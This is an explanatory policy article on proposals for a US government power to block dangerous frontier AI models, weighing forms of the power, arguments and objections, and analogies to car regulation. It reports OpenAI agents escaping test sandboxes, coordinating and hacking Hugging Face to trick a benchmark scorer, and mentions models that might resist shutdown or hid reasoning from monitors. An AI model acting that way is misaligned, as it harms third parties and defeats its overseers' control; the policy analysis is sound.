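# Government power to block the deployment of dangerous frontier AI models

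## What it means for a government to block an AI model

The power to block an AI model is a government's legal authority to prevent, restrict or reverse the release of a highly capable AI system that it judges too dangerous. Researchers and AI executives have argued for some version of this power since at least 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for it on 10 June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay aimed mainly at the United States.

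Amodei's proposal would require any model above a threshold of computing power to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could speed up the other three. If the tests pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" deployment. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks, and he wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

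People who favour "a power to block" may want quite different laws. The phrase "block or deter" can describe requiring an agency's approval before anyone may use a model, or imposing a fine that a company might decide to pay. In the Advanced AI Framework published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) offers policymakers a range of mechanisms to choose from and combine, and concedes that there is much room for debate about which is best.

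### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, requiring that the model *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper uses "could" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. Its definition excludes narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, which it says other rules should handle.

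Since nobody can observe danger in advance, most proposals sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Anthropic's proposal would cover models above 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because developers can estimate compute in advance, *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, uses it to bring models under supervision before training begins. Compute is still a crude measure because better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

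Deployment means making a model available for use. A company can give access to a few chosen partners, or sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface while the model stays on its own servers. In both cases it can later withdraw access. It can also publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can copy and run. *Certified Safe* describes the weights as effectively a single computer file, and possession of that file as equivalent to having trained the model. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMa model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on multiple websites within a week, and by then an order to Meta could not have recovered those copies.

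Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A power to block only public releases would not have covered that use of the model. Below, "deployment" on its own means use by people outside the developer.

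An authority would normally judge a model together with its safeguards, the measures that limit what users can do with it, such as refusals, filters and checks on who is asking. The test in Anthropic's framework, for instance, is whether models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe with active safeguards taken into account. A company whose model is blocked can then build better filters and seek approval again.

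Anderljung and colleagues sketch a rough scale of outcomes. A model with no severe risk needs no special restriction. When test results are inconclusive, the developer might limit who receives the weights and watch for new evidence for perhaps 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses and some safe ones needs strict guardrails. A model should stay unreleased only when no mitigation is reliable enough, and the developer should then consider deleting it.

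### Five forms of the power

The forms differ in who has to act, who has to prove something, and what happens if the authority does not decide in time. The last of these, the default rule, matters a great deal.

Under pre-approval, also called licensing, a developer may not deploy a model until an authority approves it. The developer must apply and carry the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm needs explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. If the authority makes no decision, the model stays off the market, but legislators can soften that default. The American drug law of 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the Food and Drug Administration could deny an application only within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 lengthened the period to 180 days.

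A review window with a veto gives the government a fixed period to look for problems in a model before it can be released. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one example, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Before first releasing a model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The burden of finding problems would therefore fall on the NSA, and the developer could deploy the model if the government didn't finish the review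 in time.

An agency may instead have to go to court. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to lawmakers in October 2026 would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company has since said it will revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates. Under this approach, the developer is free to release the model until the agency persuades the judge to suspend it. Anthropic's framework also mentions a faster variant for imminent risks, a provisional restriction that takes effect before a court rules and lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

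A recall applies to models already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Broadband Breakfast reports. The model keeps running unless the authority acts and justifies its order, but the authority can use evidence from real events, whereas a pre-release reviewer has to forecast. Something close to a recall has already happened. US export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026, and it restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

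Under deterrent penalties, the company decides whether to deploy, knowing that an agency may later prove a violation and seek a fine. No official forbids deployment in advance. If no agency pursues a case, the model stays deployed and the company pays no fine.

Whether a fine deters a company from deploying a model then depends on its size relative to the company's revenue. The Kill Switch bill provides for up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, sets a minimum of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme. A fine of $1 million or $2 million a day would hurt a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but might not hurt one with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. That is presumably why Anthropic's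 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page that shares its title with Amodei's essay, ties penalties to global annual revenue and raises them for repeated violations.

Proposals combine these forms. Lieu's bill includes both recall and daily fines, and Anthropic's framework lists fines, bans on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

### One model under each rule

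Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to sell access from 1 April, keeping the weights to itself. On 20 March, an independent evaluator reports that users can bypass the model's filters and get serious help with attacks on power grids. The company disputes the finding, but it could have stronger filters ready by 1 June. Suppose also that the evaluator is right, and that if the model is available to the public, criminals will use it in an attack on 10 May.

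| Form of the power | If the authority acts | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | The authority refuses on 25 March, tests the new filters in June and approves release on 1 July. | The model is still off the market in December, new filters or not. |
| Review window (30 days, plus 30) | The authority extends the review on 31 March and recommends stronger filters on 20 April. Release follows on 1 June. | Release on 1 April, as planned. |
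| Court order | The agency files on 24 March. A judge suspends the release on 31 March and lifts the order on 10 June. | Release on 1 April. |
| Recall | Release on 1 April and attack on 10 May. The company reports the attack on 25 May and the shutdown order comes on 27 May. | Release on 1 April. The model stays available after the attack. |
| Deterrent penalties | The company expects a large fine and waits until 1 June. | Release on 1 April, with no fine. |

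In four of the five cases, the flawed model goes on the market on the date the company wanted if the government does nothing. Pre-approval is the exception, and it is also the only rule under which a slow office could keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. If the evaluator had been wrong, a working pre-approval system would still have made the company and its customers wait three months, while a judge might have dismissed the case in a week. But the evaluator was right, and a judge on 31 March might still have dismissed the case, unconvinced by the warning of an attack that was six weeks away.

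The recall comes too late to protect the power grid. The public has access to the model for 56 days, including 17 days after the attack, and the reporting deadline accounts for part of that 17-day delay. If the company had published the weights on 1 April, the order of 27 May would shut down the company's own service but leave every other copy of the model running.

To deter a company from releasing a model early, a fine must be large, and there must be a credible prospect that the government will collect it. Suppose the company expects to earn $3 million a day from the model. Releasing it on 1 April instead of 1 June would bring in an extra 61 days of revenue, or $183 million. A fine of $2 million a day over the same period would total $122 million, so the company would do better by releasing even if it were certain to pay. At $20 million a day, the fine would total $1.22 billion, and the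 company would do better by waiting unless it put the chance of paying below about 15 percent. This calculation ignores lawsuits, reputation and conscience, all of which could push a company to wait.

The names of the forms can mislead, because changing the default rule can make one form work much like another. Suppose the pre-approval authority had a 60-day deadline, like that of 1938. If a company applied on 1 March and the authority had not decided by the end of 30 April, the company could release its model. The developer would still formally carry the burden of proof, but an understaffed authority would have little more control in practice than under a review window.

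### What a blocking power is not

Governments have other tools for dealing with dangerous models, and supporters of those tools sometimes oppose a blocking power.

Anthropic supported several state transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Amodei says these laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic plan that focused enforcement on false statements and gave developers 30 days to correct a violation before any penalty. A developer could satisfy a pure disclosure rule by truthfully publishing an alarming test result, then release the model anyway. Disclosure can still give an authority with further powers evidence to act on.

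Liability lets a court award damages after a harm. Like a penalty, it can also deter a developer beforehand, and *Certified Safe* treats existing negligence liability as one more cost for the firm to weigh. But a regulator can seek a penalty for an unsafe deployment before anyone has been hurt.

Voluntary testing lets officials examine a model but not block its release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, according to MeriTalk. The 30-day period resembles the one in Gottheimer's bill, but under the order a developer can decline to take part, or can release the model despite the government's objections.

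A blocking power requires a judgment about each model, whereas a general pause stops a whole class of work, whatever the tests of any particular model show. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that bills introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Until then, no one could train or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Amodei's call for a slowdown that month was separate from the proposal in his June essay, and it depended largely on coordination between companies and governments, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported. If an authority with pre-approval power approves nothing, the effect is close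 to a pause, because every new model has to wait.

### Where the idea came from

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed AI licensing to a Senate subcommittee. He said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that rules should govern specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, the Associated Press (2023) reported. Later that year, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the licensing idea in more detail. They contrasted penalties after the fact with licences in advance, and distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one.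 They argued that a deployment licence might not be enough, because models can be stolen before release, companies use models internally, and some models may never be meant for the public. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested a potential for large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

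By Amodei's account, Anthropic took longer to ask for binding rules because in 2023 and 2024 it could see that serious risks might come but not what form they would take. A law written too early might have added paperwork while missing the real dangers. For that reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic settled on transparency, partly to produce evidence that could guide later legislation. This account doesn't quite match the record, since *Certified Safe* lists Amodei among the public supporters of approval regulation and cites Senate material from July 2023. Amodei writes that the evidence had changed by 2026, above all because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company says discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now thinks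 rules modeled on aviation are right for the present stage, and he allows that governments may need harsher ones if AI systems come to look less like aircraft and more like weaponizable nuclear material.

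## The argument for a blocking power and the objections to each step

The argument for letting a government block an AI model has six premises. Anyone who rejects one of them has a reason to want a weaker or different law.

1. Some frontier models can contribute to a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can make good a catastrophe afterwards, so liability is not enough.
3. Developers will not reliably hold back dangerous models on their own.
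4. Publishing test results does not stop a release.
5. Officials can know enough to decide which models to block.
6. Deployment is the right point at which to intervene.

### Premise 1: some frontier models can contribute to a catastrophe

The most detailed public evidence concerns cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

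Those exercises test single skills, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

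According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model did better, solving The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These figures are rough because they come from only ten attempts, and chance alone could easily explain a rise from three successes to six. The longer trend is more certain. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, though AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new one.

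The simulated networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, and the model started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but that how well it would do against well-defended ones is not yet known.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the developer's account. OpenAI was testing several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, got stuck on these 198 tasks, broke out of their isolated test environments and reached the internet. They left one another messages in a shared software store and began looking for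 answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July, without any human directing them to do so, they used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, exploited previously unknown flaws, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was one of three investigators who spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's full report of the same name (2026). METR and Redwood are independent research organisations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked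 Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt adds that their brief did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own inquiry. For events before and after that week, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account.

The theft of credentials and some private data is far less serious than mass death. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way in favour of mandatory vetting, Sexton (2026) concedes that the catastrophic effects of AI are still theoretical but insists that the capabilities, especially in cyber, are not. This seems fair. The premise is only that models *can contribute* to a catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face's servers doesn't show that a model could help breach a hospital network or a power grid, but the inference isn't far-fetched.

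A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that only the risk a model adds to what attackers can already get matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a version of this objection, which is that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. On this view, blocking a model protects almost nobody if criminals can already use an equally capable one.

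For a single decision, added risk is the right measure. But a few months without a catastrophe after a launch are very little evidence that the release was safe. A release that carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per year would get through its first three months without one about 99 times in 100. Small additions to risk also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point over the best model already available. An authority that blocked only models adding two points or more would approve all ten, and the yearly chance would end up ten points higher. An authority that measures added risk therefore also needs a fixed baseline, so that it can identify the model that brings the total increase past an acceptable level.

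### Premise 2: nobody can make good a catastrophe afterwards

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Society lets companies take risks with other people's safety on the understanding that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm, and an opinion essay in Common Dreams about Anthropic's share offering argues that this understanding justifies limited liability. When a chemical plant explodes, for example, courts and insurers can usually make someone pay. But no fund can compensate for a catastrophe, the essay argues, so only regulation in advance is adequate.

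That claim involves two problems, one of which is insolvency. If a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. If safeguards costing $5 billion would remove the danger entirely, society should want them, but a company thinking only of money would refuse. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

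The problem shrinks as developers grow, because larger companies have more to lose. Common Dreams cites a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic. But a catastrophe would itself destroy much of that value before any victim reached a court.

The other problem with liability is that money can't bring back the dead. Liability can't compensate the people killed, but it could still deter, since the threat of ruin might keep a company careful even if no victim were ever paid. The case against relying on liability therefore also depends on the insolvency problem.

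People who favour liability and insurance reply that legislators could require developers to carry insurance far beyond their own assets. Insurers, with their own money at stake, would test models and charge more for dangerous ones. Courts could also award extra damages after near misses. If roughly one incident in a hundred of a certain kind turned into a $2 trillion catastrophe, a court could charge $20 billion for each of the other ninety-nine, which a $100 billion company could pay. The developer would then pay close to the full expected cost while it could still be sued.

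These repairs would help, but somebody would still have to judge the danger in advance. A court needs someone to estimate the figure of one in a hundred. A catastrophe might also come without any near misses. Insurers can go bankrupt too, and may refuse to cover losses on this scale. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would cover a given model, the model couldn't be deployed, so the law would have given private companies a blocking power.

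Legislators can combine liability with a blocking power. Senate negotiators want both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Common Dreams essay also combines them, calling for federal licences as well as insurance and compensation funds scaled to the plausible harm. It would make executives personally liable too, which partly addresses the problem of insolvency, because a manager may fear prison even when the company has no assets left to lose.

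### Premise 3: developers will not reliably restrain themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

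Amodei, writing about the policy in general, argues for keeping such rules flexible. He says that when a company binds itself to a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. This is a better reason to revise a checklist than to give up a promise to stop. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead won't pause when the race is close, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

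OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is evidence to the contrary. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. It also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

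Developers do sometimes hold back, since no statute forced these delays and they presumably cost a good deal of money. But the premise is about whether developers do so reliably, and the record on that is worse. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the software store, evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion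 on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

In that account, the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it, and nothing suggests greed. Commercial pressure is a separate worry. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, relaying an Axios investigation, says that staff at both companies feared their leaders would put profits before safety. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part comes to about $3.5 billion a month, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

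Developers who are usually careful might still not prevent harm, because a single release can do the damage. If six developers each decided once, independently, whether to release a dangerous model, and each had a 90 percent chance of holding it back, the chance that all six would do so would be about 53 percent. A developer that waits also loses customers to those that don't, so careful companies have reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

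### Premise 4: publishing test results does not stop a release

Hardly anyone disputes this as a matter of law. Defenders of transparency count on others, such as customers, investors or prosecutors, to react to an alarming result.

Anthropic's share offering gives a rough idea of how investors react to warnings about AI risk. In its draft prospectus, the company told investors that its models might resist being switched off, and that the dangers of advanced AI for humanity might be "catastrophic or existential", according to Common Dreams, citing Reuters. The offering went ahead in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an investigation Axios published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. That day Anthropic's shares fell below their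 offering price for the first time in premarket trading, International Business Times UK reports. Other factors may have caused the fall, and a lower share price does not take a model off the market.

Even fully informed investors are also likely to react too little. They price the danger to their own money, but, as in the insolvency problem, the public bears most of the danger of a catastrophe.

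Voluntary testing has a similar gap, since developers can at any time stop working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Sexton says nobody would tolerate that in other industries that could threaten public safety.

The strongest argument for disclosure rules over a blocking power is that a mistake by officials would waste some staff time rather than keep a useful model from everyone. How much this matters depends on how often officials would be wrong.

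### Premise 5: officials can know enough to decide

Amodei raises two objections to the kind of regulation he proposes. The first comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can gather it. Amodei says regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules are often both ineffective and burdensome. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. People can't foresee what a technology will do early on, and by the time they can see it, the technology has spread and is hard to control.

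Hayek's objection is much stronger against estimating what the public loses when a model is blocked than against assessing the model's danger. A small team can test whether a model can take over a simulated network, as AISI did. But the loss from a three-month delay depends on what thousands of hospitals, laboratories and companies would have done with the model, and most of them could not say in advance. An authority that considers only catastrophic risk doesn't have to estimate those benefits, but its refusals will still prevent some of them. Amodei's limit of four risks therefore reduces what officials must know about the danger without helping them judge what the public would lose.

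Amodei's answer to Collingridge is that the early period is over, because the main risks are now definite enough to write into law. The dilemma is also milder for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because officials can allow its release, learn from what happens and still order its withdrawal. The dilemma applies in full if the developer publishes the weights.

Even on the technical question, knowledge goes out of date quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's longest tasks that they reached the limit of what those tasks could measure. The later version of Mythos Preview finished a simulation that the earlier one had failed to finish, so a verdict on one version may not hold for the next. International Business Times UK also relays claims from sources that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden how they reach their answers or produced misleading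 explanations for the people monitoring them.

It is also unclear who would review the models. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year. He grants that developers ship frontier models on a timescale of months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Private auditors might be quicker, but the developers would pay them, which gives auditors a reason to approve models in order to keep their clients. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer, whose bill would give the job to the National Security Agency, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

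In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) makes a different criticism, that the industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model "safe" or "dangerous". He calls approval processes like those for drugs deeply flawed and a poor fit for fast-moving AI. But he thinks the informal pressure the White House applied in 2026 may be worse, because a formal process at least obliges officials to publish reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to create a process with clear parameters that apply only to significant risks. His position is closer to that of supporters of a statutory power than his language suggests, although he would give officials much less discretion.

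Either officials or the developer will decide whether a model is released, so officials' judgment should be compared with the developer's. The developer knows its model better than any agency could, but it has a financial interest in the decision. Its managers can also be ignorant, as in July 2026, when the people in charge at OpenAI did not understand something that some of their colleagues had seen in May. An outside reviewer can be useful without knowing more than the developer, as long as it sees the same evidence and gains nothing from the release. This argument supports an authority that checks a developer's evidence on a few defined dangers, but not one that tries to judge whether a model is good for society.

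### Premise 6: deployment is the right point to intervene

Release is a convenient point for the government to intervene because it happens on a known date and multiplies the number of people who could misuse the model. But some of the danger arises before release, or in places where a blocking order would have no effect.

The attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI. A research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, by Greenblatt's estimate. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill seems not to cover such attacks. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems offered to third parties, and incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

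Blocking a release might even increase this kind of risk, because the company would still have the model and could use it more heavily in its own research to recover its spending. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK.

One remedy is to extend the power to earlier stages. The Sanders–Casar bill would require government authorisation to develop advanced models as well as to deploy them, and its new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. But someone has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. OpenAI was running its July evaluations partly to work out what safeguards its models would need, and a rule against running untested models would have forbidden those evaluations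 as well as the attack.

For internal work, then, the law would have to specify how securely a developer must contain a model, because it would be too early to approve or reject the model itself. OpenAI's current procedure suggests one approach. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before outsiders get access. It also says that, at present, the responsible way to train frontier models is without live internet access. A legislature could make such reviews compulsory and send inspectors to check them. That would intrude more on a company's daily work than a veto over releases, and it would require more inspectors than CAISI could pay for on $15 million a year.

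An order to keep a model's weights private can be fully effective, but only before the developer publishes them. A law that provides only for recall is therefore close to useless against open-weight models, and addressing concerns about them requires a power that applies before release.

Even that power mostly delays dangerous capabilities, because other developers catch up. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face attack. If open models trail the best closed ones by three months, blocking a closed model on 1 April keeps its abilities from the public until about 1 July. If they trail by a year, the same order keeps those abilities from the public until about the following April.

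The value of a delay also depends on who uses the time. Epoch AI notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. A few months of that work could close many of the holes that attackers would otherwise use. A delay probably achieves less against biological weapons. Protecting a population takes far longer than patching a program, and Amodei warns that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology.

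Foreign models limit the power further. An American order could stop a foreign developer from selling access in the United States, but it could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad or prevent attackers in other countries from using the model. Current proposals are modest. MeriTalk reports that a second bill from Gottheimer, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would not restrict use by private companies or criminals.

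Opponents of a blocking power argue that if the United States holds its models back and China does not, the United States gives up an economic and military advantage and gets little safety in return, because dangerous models will arrive anyway.

Amodei agrees that the lead matters enormously. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he wants to protect the lead by other means, through tighter export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. With a longer lead, the United States could delay a dangerous model with less risk of being overtaken.

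The essay in Common Dreams rejects the race itself. It treats the rivalry as a collective-action problem that governments can solve with enforceable agreements, and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which adversaries negotiated during the Cold War. Inspectors would have physical sites to check, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and frontier training needs huge data centres. But by the essay's own account Washington has not offered Beijing a verifiable agreement, and after his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump accepted only a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Amodei's reply is more practical for now because it relies on export controls that already exist.

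The argument about China is strongest against a halt to training or a long series of blocked models. It is much weaker against a three-month hold on one public release, because the developer could keep using the model in its research and the government could use it for defence. The company would lose revenue that might have paid for a successor, but not three months of progress. A power over public releases does little harm to America's position because it leaves the strongest models running inside the companies, but this also leaves a danger in place, since the Hugging Face attack began there.

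### Where most of the dispute lies

Most of the serious disagreement concerns the last two premises, that officials can know enough and that deployment is the right place to act. Since the evidence of 2026, the argument over danger has largely been about how much risk each new model adds, and proposals to strengthen liability can be adopted together with a blocking power. The doubts about the last two premises favor opposite kinds of legislation. People who distrust officials' judgment will want a narrow power over a few defined risks, with the agency carrying the burden of proof, while people who think the next serious accident will happen inside a laboratory will want officials involved months before a release, when officials know least about the model.

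## How cars, aircraft and medicines are kept off the market, and whether AI models are similar

In May 2026, while the White House was considering an executive order on frontier models, the presidential economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on Fox Business that future AI models might go through a process so that they are "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". His remark is reported in a newsletter article republished by Encode, an AI policy group. The order that followed in June made testing voluntary. Amodei puts AI in the same class as cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated.

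American law treats cars, aircraft and medicines very differently. A carmaker can sell a new model without government approval of its crash safety. An aircraft maker needs one approval for the design and another for the factory. A drug company must submit its trial plans to the government before it first tests a drug on people.

### Cars: sell first, recall later

Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. Manufacturers check for themselves that a new model meets the standards, label the cars as compliant, and start selling them without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA buys some cars to test and collects complaints from drivers.

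A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A company that finds such a defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If the company denies the defect, NHTSA can investigate, hear the company's case in public and order a recall. The company can then go to court, where the government has to prove its case. Few disputes get that far, because most companies recall their cars without being ordered to.

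Recalls can be slow. In 2008, carmakers began recalling cars with Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal at the driver. The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags. The airbags killed more than two dozen people in the United States, some of them years after the recalls began, and many owners never brought their cars in for repair.

Software has made some recalls much faster. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the cars a remedy over the air. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. A developer that patches a model's filters after a dangerous failure would also face the question of whether the patch worked.

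In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before the maker can sell it. The authority bases its decision on tests that an authorised laboratory carries out or witnesses. Approval in one member country is valid in all the others. The maker then certifies that every car it builds matches the approved type.

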